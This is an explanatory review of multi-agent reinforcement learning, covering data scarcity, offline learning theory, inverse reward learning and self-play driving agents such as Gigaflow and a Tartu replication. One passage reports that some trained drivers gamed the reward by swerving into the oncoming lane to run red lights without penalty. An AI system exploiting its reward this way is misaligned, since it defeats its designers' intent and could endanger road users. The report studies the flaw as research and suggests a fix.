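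Without memory, agents cannot reciprocate, so cooperation should depend on whether $w$ is above 0.2 or 0.4 under either learning rule. With memory and $w = 0$, the original rewards allow two equilibria. If LOLA agents cooperate, independent learners defect, and no agent can gain by deviating, the learning rule has determined which equilibrium the agents reach. If agents cooperate even though one of them could gain by deviating, as the sellers apparently did, learning has stopped before reaching an equilibrium, and more exploration should reduce cooperation.

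At higher weights, the researchers could also delay the part of the reward that comes from the other agent's payoff, as Hughes and colleagues did with guilt and envy. Scaling up that part to offset the extra discounting would keep the best policies the same, but the delay would make it harder for agents to connect the reward with their actions. If cooperation then disappeared, the timing of the reward would have mattered as well as its size.

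## Why recordings of real interaction are scarce

A computer can play the same game thousands of times to compare different rewards, but nobody can run that experiment with real drivers or negotiators. Designers who want agents to learn from people depend on recordings, and outside games there are few good recordings of several parties interacting. Even a large collection can lack the situations an agent most needs to learn from.

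### What a simulator provides

According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), reinforcement learning needs far more driving than anyone can safely collect on real roads. Researchers can use simulators instead, but those that render realistic camera images are slow, so many researchers use simpler ones that represent traffic as objects such as vehicles and lanes.

One of these is PufferDrive. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that it runs at 390,000 steps a second on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports more than a million simulation steps a second, but about 46,000 once the neural network's calculations and learning are included. At that rate, a training run of 1.5 billion steps took about nine hours on a single T4, an older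 and much weaker card. If each step is a tenth of a second of one car's driving, the run amounts to almost five years of nonstop driving.

A simulator also stores what every agent observed and did, and it calculates the reward at each step because the reward function is part of the program. Researchers can return it to the same situation as often as they like. The *Pong* researchers, for example, could change the reward for scoring and retrain both players from scratch.

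Someone has to program a simulator, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization* that accurate ones are costly or even infeasible for most real applications. Calculating how a car brakes is fairly easy, but calculating how a pedestrian responds to a car that edges forward is much harder. Researchers hope to learn this kind of behaviour from recordings.

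### What a recording leaves out

A recording of an interaction has to capture everyone involved at the same time. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, published by the self-driving car company Waymo, does this for short traffic scenes. Each scene lasts nine seconds, divided into 90 steps, and contains a map of the road and the movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Software estimated these movements from sensor data.

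The recorded scenes do not show what each road user was trying to do. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* therefore uses each road user's last recorded position as its goal in training. A driver who was still crossing a junction when the scene ended may get a goal in the middle of the junction. The scenes also do not show what each person knew, such as whether a driver who failed to slow down for a cyclist had seen the cyclist.

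Recordings of real interaction also contain no rewards. A driver weighs speed against comfort and risk, but a recording contains only the resulting movements. Before reinforcement learning can use the recording, someone has to write a reward function or infer one from the behaviour.

Finally, a recording cannot show how others would have reacted if one participant had acted differently. In one test in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, a trained policy controls one car while all the others repeat their recorded movements. If the trained car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind it keeps to its recorded path and may hit it, whereas a real driver would probably have braked too.

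Raw data may be less scarce than usable data. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Formanek, Beyers and colleagues, 2024) points out that operators of complex systems can often record a lot of data during normal operation. But records of people's journeys or negotiations reveal a lot about those people, and companies have commercial reasons not to share them.

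### How the collections compare

Online games avoid most of these problems because the software has to process every move and can save it. Researchers therefore have replays of people playing StarCraft II and Diplomacy, and the anchored agents' human data came from the Diplomacy replays. The software can also save the score and any information hidden from players, such as cards in Hanabi, but it can't record the players' intentions.

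Even so, games between people are rare compared with games between agents:

| Source | Who is acting | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek training | Learning agents | About 458 million games to reach the last phase |
| One PufferDrive training run | Learning agents | 1.5 billion steps |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset, training part | Real road users | 500,000 scenes of nine seconds |
| Public Hanabi set for two players | People on one website | Fewer than 2,000 games |
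| *Overcooked* recordings from 2019 | People | About 16 games per kitchen |

A nine-second traffic scene contains much less interaction than a whole game, but the gap between 16 games and 458 million is too large for this difference to matter much.

Honor of Kings, a team battle game, has over 100 million daily players, but the recorded games that Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) published in *Hokoff* for training agents were all played by AI models. A typical dataset contains 1,000 games, and those for smaller exercises, such as collecting gold, contain 100. Using models let the researchers set each side's skill level, and they criticise a StarCraft II collection made from human replays for lacking variety in skill. Experiments with the *Hokoff* data are better controlled as a result, but the recordings contain no human conventions.

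### Learning without trying things out

Offline learning means learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without new interaction. Ordinary Q-learning works badly offline because it relies on the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose ten actions never occur in the data, all have a true value of 0, and the network's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or about 99.9 per cent. An agent that could interact would try an overestimated action and discover the mistake, but an offline agent keeps the wrong value and also uses it to estimate the value of earlier actions.

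Adding agents makes the problem worse because the number of joint actions grows so quickly that most will never occur in the data.

A common remedy is to keep the agents close to the recorded behaviour, with the same kind of penalty that pulls an agent towards an anchor policy. Wang and colleagues subtract $\alpha \ln(\pi(a)/\mu(a))$ from the reward, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the joint action $a$ under the new policies, $\mu(a)$ is its probability under the recorded ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the recorded agents chose their actions independently, given what each of them observed, the joint penalty is simply the sum of one penalty per agent:

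$$\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} = \sum_i \ln\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\mu_i(a_i)}$$

Wang and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones on almost all of their simulated tasks, which were all cooperative. If the other agents have interests of their own, a learner that stays close to the recorded behaviour can be unprepared for what they might do.

### Why recordings of the equilibrium are not enough

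A single agent can learn the best policy from data that covers only that policy, because it loses nothing by assuming that everything it has not seen is bad. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that the same kind of data is not enough in a game between two opponents.

Their proof uses two small games. Player 1 chooses Up or Down, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount shown. The data contains three of the four combinations:

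| Player 1, player 2 | In the data? | Payment in game 1 | Payment in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Up, Right | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Down, Right | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Down, Left | No | 0 | 1 |

In game 1, the only equilibrium is Up and Left. Player 1's payoff would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching to Down, and player 2 would lose 0.50 instead of 0.25 by switching to Right. In game 2, the only equilibrium is Down and Right. Player 1's payoff would drop from 0.75 to 0.50 by switching, and player 2 would lose 1 instead of 0.75.

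The data include both equilibria, but a learner can't tell which game it is in. The data lack the combination of actions in which one player alone leaves the equilibrium. That player is player 1 in game 1 and player 2 in game 2.

Randomising doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the learned policies choose Up with probability $p$ and Left with probability $q$. In game 1, player 1 could get $0.5 - 0.25q$ by always playing Up, and player 2 could pay only $0.25p$ by always playing Left. The difference between these two amounts is the sum of what the players would gain by switching, so their total gain from best responses is at least

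$$0.25\,(2 - p - q)$$

In game 2, the same calculation for Down and Right gives at least $0.25\,(p + q)$. The lower bounds for the two games always add up to 0.5, so in at least one game the players could gain at least 0.25. A million more recordings of the same three combinations would not change this, but one recording of Down and Left would show which game the players are in.

Cui and Du show that the data generally has to cover every case in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. With such data, their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, and its error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data.

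If each player has ten actions and the equilibrium is a single pair of actions, this requirement covers only 19 of the 100 pairs. But people behaving sensibly rarely produce the 18 pairs in which just one player departs from the equilibrium. In traffic, for example, the data would have to show what happens when one driver runs a red light and everyone else drives normally. Such events are uncommon, and staging them would be dangerous.

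### A perfect copy that others can exploit

The same gap affects agents that only imitate. If two people play tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, they cooperate in every round, so a recording of any length contains only cooperation. An agent that always cooperates matches the recording perfectly and earns the same return of $3/(1-0.9) = 30$.

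But its partner can now defect in every round and earn $5/(1-0.9) = 50$. Against a real tit-for-tat player, defecting every time would have earned only $5 + 0.9/(1-0.9) = 14$. The two people never had to punish each other, so the recording doesn't show the threat that kept them cooperating.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved this in general in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. They consider a coordinator that recommends actions to several agents, such as a navigation app that suggests routes to drivers. A new version of the app can learn to match an earlier version's recommendations exactly in every situation in the data. If all drivers follow the recommendations, they do as well as before. But a driver who ignores them may reach a situation that the earlier version never produced, where the new app's recommendations to the other drivers could be bad. The driver's gain from disobeying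 can grow in proportion to the length of the game.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, measured how much coverage an imitator needs by comparing how often a situation occurs after one player switches to a best response with how often it occurs in the recordings. If a situation makes up one step in 10 after the switch but one in 10,000 in the recordings, the ratio is 1,000. If it occurs after the switch but never in the recordings, the ratio is infinite. They constructed a zero-sum game with an infinite ratio in which no offline imitator can find an equilibrium, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of how the players' actions change the situation.

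*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) adds that when the ratio is finite, the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to the ratio's worst-case value. A learner might then need 1,000 times as many recordings to see enough of one rare but important situation.

Imitation is safer in some games. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, show that an exact copy is an equilibrium if the experts visit every possible situation. They also prove a guarantee for experts whose policies are dominant, meaning that each policy is best whatever the others do. The imitator then doesn't need to know how others would respond to a deviation. With $n$ agents and a copying error of $\epsilon$, the most any agent could gain by deviating is roughly

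$$\frac{n\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

up to a constant factor. For two agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this comes to 200. Since rewards in their model lie between −1 and 1, no agent could ever gain more than 200 anyway, so the guarantee only becomes useful when the copying error is well below one per cent.

These results all describe the worst case, in which someone looks for a weakness and exploits it. A self-driving car may rarely meet such a driver. But other road users could learn over time that a certain car always gives way, and they would have a reason to take advantage of it.

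### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

Another idea, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer the reward the recorded people were pursuing and then train agents on it. An agent that knew the real reward could work out for itself how to respond to deviations.

Unfortunately, many rewards fit the same behaviour, as Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) explain in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose we watch two hunters who always hunt stag together. All we can conclude is that neither would do better by switching to hare alone. Each of the following rewards for a hunter is consistent with that:

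| Hunter, partner | Stag hunt from earlier | Hunter who prefers stag | Indifferent hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hare, stag | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stag, hare | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hare, hare | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The recordings limit only the first two rows. If the partner starts hunting hare, a hunter with the first reward should also hunt hare, one with the second should keep hunting stag, and one with the third has no reason to prefer either. An agent trained on the wrong reward may therefore behave correctly until its partner does something new.

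A single agent's behaviour can also be explained by more than one reward. For example, a reward that is always 0 fits every recording, because it makes all behaviour equally good. But in a game, a reward that fits the recorded equilibrium can also create or remove other equilibria, and more recordings of the same equilibrium do not resolve this ambiguity. Potential-based shaping adds another ambiguity. It leaves all equilibria unchanged, so it cannot be detected from recordings of equilibrium play.

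Freihaut and Ramponi propose using people's inconsistency to infer how strongly they prefer one action to another, as well as which they prefer. They assume that agents choose better actions more often but not always, with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\lambda$ measures how random the choices are. If a hunter chooses stag nine times in ten, stag must be worth $\lambda \ln 9 \approx 2.2\lambda$ more than hare. But this works only if people's mistakes follow this pattern, and we would still have to know $\lambda$.

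They also write that this assumption makes the equilibrium unique. In the two-car game, that is true only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. With less randomness, the cars can still settle mostly on the left or mostly on the right, so a recording from one road gives little information about the other convention.

### Benchmarks built from simulated data

Most research on offline multi-agent learning uses data from simulators. Formanek and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and found that in most of them, the researchers had generated their own datasets, using different methods and labels, so one group's "medium" data might be quite different from another's. Only three papers reported how widely the returns varied.

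They then tested whether such differences affect how well agents perform. In small StarCraft battles, agents trained on data with higher average returns did better. Among datasets with the same average return, those with a moderate spread of returns worked best.

In another test, they took two public datasets for a battle of five soldiers against six. They selected 4,992 games from each so that the returns had the same average (12.05) and standard deviation (4.36). The same algorithm performed very differently on the two selections. Only 10 per cent of the combinations of situation and joint action in one dataset were distinct, compared with 83 per cent in the other. This difference in variety could plausibly explain the gap in performance, but the datasets came from different research groups and may have differed in other ways.

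A high share of distinct combinations also doesn't show that a dataset has the coverage Cui and Du require, which includes cases where one agent departs from the plan while the others follow it. For another battle, the share was 0.98 in the datasets labelled good and medium, and 0.96 in the one labelled poor. Agents that always follow the same plan can produce shares this high if their positions vary slightly from game to game.

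Formanek and colleagues converted 88 datasets to one format and published them to make experiments comparable. All the datasets come from simulators and cover cooperative tasks, which the researchers call a first step towards real applications. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced an offline benchmark for agents that exchange messages, but it also uses simulated games.

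The Honor of Kings datasets are harder, and they show how difficult it is to do better than the recorded players. Qu and colleagues tested six offline methods, including plain imitation, on games between teams of three. The table gives win rates in per cent:

| Dataset | Recorded players | Imitation | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal opponents, medium players | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Normal opponents, expert players | 82 | 52 | 84 |
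| Strong opponents, medium players | 50 | 38 | 40 |
| Strong opponents, expert players | 83 | 65 | 67 |

Only one of these results exceeds the recorded players, and only slightly. Choosing the best of six methods after the test also makes the methods look better than they are, especially with three training runs each. On simpler exercises without enemy players, some methods improved on a mixture of good and mediocre recordings. This fits the theory, since the data didn't have to cover an opponent's responses.

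Much of the progress in 2025 and 2026 has been on the theory of what data a learner needs. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) notes that most experimental work on multi-agent imitation still makes strong assumptions or covers only cooperative tasks. Driving researchers have also started using recordings to set up simulations. PufferDrive takes the map, starting positions and goals from Waymo's scenes and lets agents generate the interaction themselves. The situations are realistic, but how closely the agents' responses to each other resemble human ones depends on their training.

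### Which new data would help most

The theory most clearly supports recording deviations along with how other people respond to them. Researchers could do this safely by having people play or drive in a simulator with a partner who follows a script. In *Overcooked*, for example, the partner might suddenly stop fetching dishes. A few hundred such games could be more useful than many thousands in which each player does what the other expects.

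A second possibility is to ask people what they would do in situations that the recordings lack. MURMAIL, a method developed by Freihaut and colleagues, chooses these situations automatically. It trains an opponent with larger rewards for reaching situations where the learner's policy differs more from the expert's. The expert then provides the action to take in those situations. In a small test game where ordinary imitation failed however much data it had, MURMAIL kept improving.

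To guarantee half the error, however, the method can require 256 times as many questions, whereas ordinary imitation needs only four times as many recordings when coverage is good. In the researchers' tests, imitation was also sometimes more efficient in such cases. People's answers may be unreliable too, because a driver in a simulator is in no danger.

Recordings of less skilled people could also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer a single agent's reward from several imperfect demonstrators. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. With enough coverage, none of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal. But the method requires knowing how far from optimal each one is, and nobody has yet shown that it works for games with several agents.

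Recorded moves do not contain all the relevant information, so researchers could ask participants after a game what they were trying to achieve and how they judged their partner's moves. Their answers would not give an exact reward function, but they could rule out many rewards that fit the moves equally well.

More recordings of ordinary traffic would help agents learn driving conventions but would do less to prepare them for deviations from those conventions. Recent driving experiments suggest that even a small amount of human data can help a lot.

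## Driving as a test of written rewards against human data

Since 2025, several groups have trained driving agents by self-play, taking two approaches to making them drive like people. Some groups designed a reward with separate terms for different aspects of good driving. Others rewarded only safe arrival and used recorded human driving to encourage the agents to drive similarly. Comparing their results is the closest thing to a direct test of the two approaches, though it is not a controlled experiment because the groups used different simulators, maps and networks.

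### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented Gigaflow in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* in February 2025. Gigaflow trained one network to control all the traffic in a simulator, using no recordings of human drivers. Its reward includes a bonus for reaching a goal and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, straying from the lane and reversing. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the reward has nine individually tuned terms.

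Gigaflow gives each simulated driver its own randomly drawn weights for these terms and includes them in the network's input. One driver may therefore be penalized heavily for collisions, while another is barely penalized at all. The network must therefore handle many kinds of driver. Designers can also leave some of the tuning until after training, when they can adjust the weights to get a more cautious or bolder driver from the same network.

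Gigaflow scored 93 out of 100 on the main test routes of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In scenes that Waymo had recorded on real roads, with rule-based drivers in the other cars, it scored 99.16 per cent by its own formula, while the recorded human drives reached at most 99.07. It also drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. However, the same network controlled all the other drivers in that last test, so the figure shows how well Gigaflow drives among copies of itself.

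### The Tartu replication

Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen of the University of Tartu published *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* in August 2026. The last two had also run the *Pong* experiments. They want to put a self-play driver on the streets of Tartu, so they trained theirs on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their reward follows Gigaflow's, with a weight $C$ that differs between terms and between drivers:

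| Event | Reward | Range of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | $0.25$ | – |
| Hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second | $-C(1+0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road at $v$ metres per second | $-C(1+0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red stop line | $-C$ | 0 to 1 |
| Each step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | $-C$ | 0 to 0.01 |
| Each step at an angle $\alpha$ to the lane | $C\left[\min(\cos\alpha, 0) + 0.0025\,(1 - 2\lvert\alpha\rvert/\pi)\right]$ | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
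| Each step at a distance $d$ from the driver's preferred line | $C\left(-d + 0.05\,e^{0.5-d}\right)$ | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Each step at 2.5 m/s or faster | $0.00025\,\max(\cos\alpha, 0)$ | – |

The preferred line lies within 30 centimetres of the middle of the lane, and a step lasts a tenth of a second.

In a collision at 10 metres per second, a driver with a collision weight of $C = 1$ loses two points, the value of eight waypoints. A driver with $C = 0.1$ loses only 0.2, less than the value of one waypoint, so it gains by hitting a car if it can't reach the next waypoint otherwise. After training, drivers with weights below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only 19 per cent of pairs would include at least one such driver if drivers met at random. The other driver's weight made little difference, because a careful driver can't always avoid a reckless one.

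For the tests, the group set these weights to their maximum. They trained two kinds of network. The Deep Sets network summarises nearby objects by keeping the largest value of each feature, while the Transformer can also compare the objects with each other. On CARLA's main test routes, both scored far below Gigaflow:

| Policy | Driving score | Share of route completed | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
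| Tartu, Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 0.60 |
| Tartu, Transformer | 29 | 84% | 0.41 |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.95 |

For each route, CARLA multiplies the share completed by the infraction factor, which falls with every violation. The Transformer completed most of its routes but lost more than half its score to violations, most of which involved red lights and stop signs. Collisions were not the main reason for the lost score, since over three sets of routes it hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. The group watched recordings to see what had happened at the lights and signs.

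### What went wrong at lights and stop signs

The group inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction by then. The training reward penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red, so it did not discourage this behaviour.

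The other 16 per cent, or about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane into the junction. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so cars swerved into that lane and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

The reward penalizes this detour only lightly. At the test weights, the penalty for crossing the line is 1. If the simulator measures a car's angle against the lane it is in, the penalty for driving the wrong way is about 0.025 per step, or 0.25 per second. A two-second detour then adds up to about 0.5, half the penalty for crossing the line. Waiting has no direct penalty, but it delays every later waypoint. The group suggests an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red.

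Gigaflow's agents hardly ever ran red lights, although as far as the Tartu group knows, Gigaflow modelled the lights and the penalty for running them much as the group's own system did. If so, nearly the same written rule led to cheating in the Tartu system but not in Gigaflow, and a designer can't tell from the rule alone which will happen.

The drivers often broke CARLA's stop-sign rule because they weren't penalised for failing to stop. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the researchers treated every sign as a yield sign. In 62 per cent of 117 recorded violations, the car didn't need to interact with any other vehicle. In 24 per cent, it stopped to give way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

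In most of the inspected violations, therefore, the training reward and the benchmark had different rules. The low scores make the drivers look more dangerous than they were, and show how much a score can depend on details such as the length of a painted line.

### Coordination without the traffic code

The group also tested cars in situations it had constructed on the Tartu map. In 128 tests, a car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, and it failed to change lanes in time only once. The reward has no term for choosing the correct lane for a turn, so this result favours self-play.

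The trained drivers, however, did not reliably follow yield lines. In 63 tests, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line would have collided if both had kept going. The trained drivers never collided, but in 59 per cent of the tests the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the group hid the yield lines, the outcome changed in only one test.

These drivers followed a convention that worked among themselves but differed from the traffic code. If a human driver waited on the side road, the trained driver on the main road might wait too. Worse, a trained driver on the side road might pull out in front of a person who expects it to wait. Similarly, in CARLA, a trained driver sometimes pulled out to pass a stopped vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both braked, and neither did anything to resolve the situation. The group concludes that its drivers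 rely too much on others' cooperation.

Results at pedestrian crossings were mixed. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the driver stopped in 39 per cent of tests. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the driver stopped before the crossing in 14 per cent of tests, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove across in front in 15 per cent.

More penalties, such as one for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, might fix some of this. But the group has not found a general way to calculate whether a driver gave way at a yield line, and without one a designer can't reward giving way. The group suggests learning such behaviour from human drivers instead.

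The gap between 30 and 93 can't be attributed to the reward, because too much else differed. Gigaflow's network has about 6 million parameters, against about 600,000 for the Tartu networks, although size made little difference in the Tartu group's early trials. Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's towns, whereas the Tartu drivers sometimes got stuck in CARLA's tight turns, which their training may not have prepared them for. The Transformer also had only 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 630 for Deep Sets. The Tartu group is unsure how Gigaflow handled stop lines, because the Gigaflow paper contains conflicting statements about them. The yielding tests don't depend on this comparison.

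### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in June 2026, with a method they call spiced self-play. Their reward is +1 for coming within two metres of the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. All other guidance on how to drive comes from an anchor policy.

To make the anchor, they fitted a network to recordings of human drivers at the wheel of Waymo's cars. The smallest useful set contained 200 scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes. They froze this network and trained a new driver from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The algorithm minimises

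$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the loss of proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm that limits how far the policy changes at each update. The parameters of the driver's network are $\theta$, the anchor is $\tau$, and $\lambda$ is 0.075. The average is over the observations $o$ that the driver itself encounters in training, so the anchor also guides it in situations outside the recordings.

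The penalty runs in the opposite direction to the one used for *Diplomacy*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$. The usual version strongly penalises a driver for doing what people never do. This one strongly penalises it for never doing what people sometimes do. Suppose people keep right nine times in ten and left once in ten, and never stop in the road:

| Agent's behaviour | Usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ | Penalty here, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$ |
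|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps right 99 times in 100 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Always keeps right | 0.11 | Infinite |
| Stops one time in 20, otherwise the same as people | Infinite | 0.05 |

A network's probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice the infinite penalties are very large finite ones. The reversed version could suit an anchor trained on little human data. Half an hour of ordinary driving may not contain an emergency stop, and the usual penalty would then discourage the agent from making one. But the reversed version does less to prevent behaviour no person would show. The experiments don't isolate the effect of reversing the penalty.

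The researchers tested the drivers in 10,000 new Waymo scenes where every other road user repeated its recorded movements. They counted a collision as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front and the tested car was moving towards it. For comparison, they tested SMART, a model that imitates recorded traffic, in a version trained on the full Waymo set.

| Driver | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without incident |
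|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART (imitation) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

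Self-play anchored to 30 minutes of human driving data had a third as many at-fault collisions as self-play without an anchor, and fewer than half as many as SMART. SMART covered 88.5 per cent of the route on average, so its low arrival rate is partly due to stopping short.

The anchor also made collisions less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 per cent to 2.0 per cent. Serious injuries become much more likely at that level.

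Anchored drivers also took longer to reach their destination, 64 steps on average instead of 38. The reward favors speed, because with a discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 38 steps is worth $0.99^{38} \approx 0.68$ and arriving after 64 steps only 0.53. Human drivers usually try to arrive on time rather than as early as possible. A designer could add a penalty for haste but would have to decide how fast is too fast in every situation, whereas anchoring bases this on the recordings.

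### Questions about the half-hour result

The table also shows that the 30-minute anchor reduced all collisions by 0.7 percentage points but increased departures from the road by 0.8. The share of drives that ended without an incident was therefore almost the same, at 96.8 per cent with the anchor and 96.7 per cent without it. Avoiding a collision may be worth occasionally leaving the road, but that depends on which failure is judged to be worse. The overall success rate improved more clearly with three hours of data or more.

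Ten minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions but raised total collisions from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent, because collisions that weren't the driver's fault rose from 0.6 to 2.5 per cent. With 30 minutes, those not-at-fault collisions were still at 1.3 per cent. The increase may come from anchored drivers slowing down more often and being hit from behind by replayed cars. But the at-fault measure also excludes collisions that the tested driver provoked by doing something unexpected.

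Replayed traffic is also a limited test of getting along with people because a driver can do well by learning to avoid cars that never react to it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some drivers directly against the replays. These drivers had at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in replayed traffic, lower than any anchored driver, but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they met copies of themselves.

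A further test used rule-based drivers that follow the middle of their lane and adjust their speed to the car ahead. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the results were:

| Driver | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | At-fault collisions with rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
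| Anchor from 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.3 to 0.5 points. Against traffic that reacts, the 30-minute anchor's advantage shrank to one point, and the three-hour anchor's nearly disappeared. When the researchers trained drivers on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, the 30-minute anchor did slightly worse than no anchor against rule-based traffic (3.5 per cent compared with 3.2 per cent). The 30-hour anchor did better than no anchor in both cases.

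The half-hour figure also excludes much of the real-road data used in training. Self-play used maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, totalling 125 hours. The driver with a 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 14 per cent of tests when self-play used ten scenes, compared with 0.7 per cent when it used 50,000. Maps, starting positions and destinations are cheaper to collect than demonstrations of good driving, but the destinations still come from real drivers.

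The anchor is still useful, even though it imitates people poorly. On its own, the network cloned from 30 minutes of data completed only 37 per cent of replayed scenes without an incident, yet it changed the behaviour of a driver that had learned its skills by other means. The evidence that it made the driver more human in pace and style is stronger than the evidence that it made the driver safer around people.

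### More human data, or better-written rewards

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on human data. It anchors self-play to a large model of human traffic trained on the full Waymo set, using the penalty in its usual direction and adding a reward for actions that the model considers likely. The penalty mattered much more than this added reward. With the penalty in place, removing the written reward for reaching the destination did not make the driver less realistic, but the system still kept written penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

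At the other end, *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a system from the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, uses a written reward in the style of Gigaflow and no human driving. It takes only maps from real data and fills them with randomly placed traffic, construction sites, crashed cars and pedestrians who step into the road. It also requires drivers to slow down at a stop sign and wait before crossing the line, so at least this part of the traffic code can be written down.

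TerraZero scored 94.19 on val14, a test of ordinary driving in real cities, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. It had a larger lead on InterPlan, which tests unusual situations such as accident sites, scoring 70.87 compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner. A designer who thinks of such a situation can create it in a simulator.

TerraZero and SPACeR also took the same test of realism, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. It simulates each recorded scene 32 times and compares speeds, distances and positions with what happened in the recording. The score runs from 0 to 1:

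| Driver | Use of human driving | Realism, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a simple reward | None | 0.710 | 0.648 | 3.8% |
| HR-PPO | Small anchor policy | 0.716 | 0.668 | 4.4% |
| SPACeR | Large anchor model | 0.741 | 0.729 | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.6% |
| CAT-K | Pure imitation | 0.766 | – | 6% |

For vehicles, the written reward matched the strongest anchor. This suggests that an agent can learn to drive like a human without human data, at least as this test measures it. Pedestrians and cyclists remained less realistic without human data, perhaps because lanes and traffic rules determine less of how people walk.

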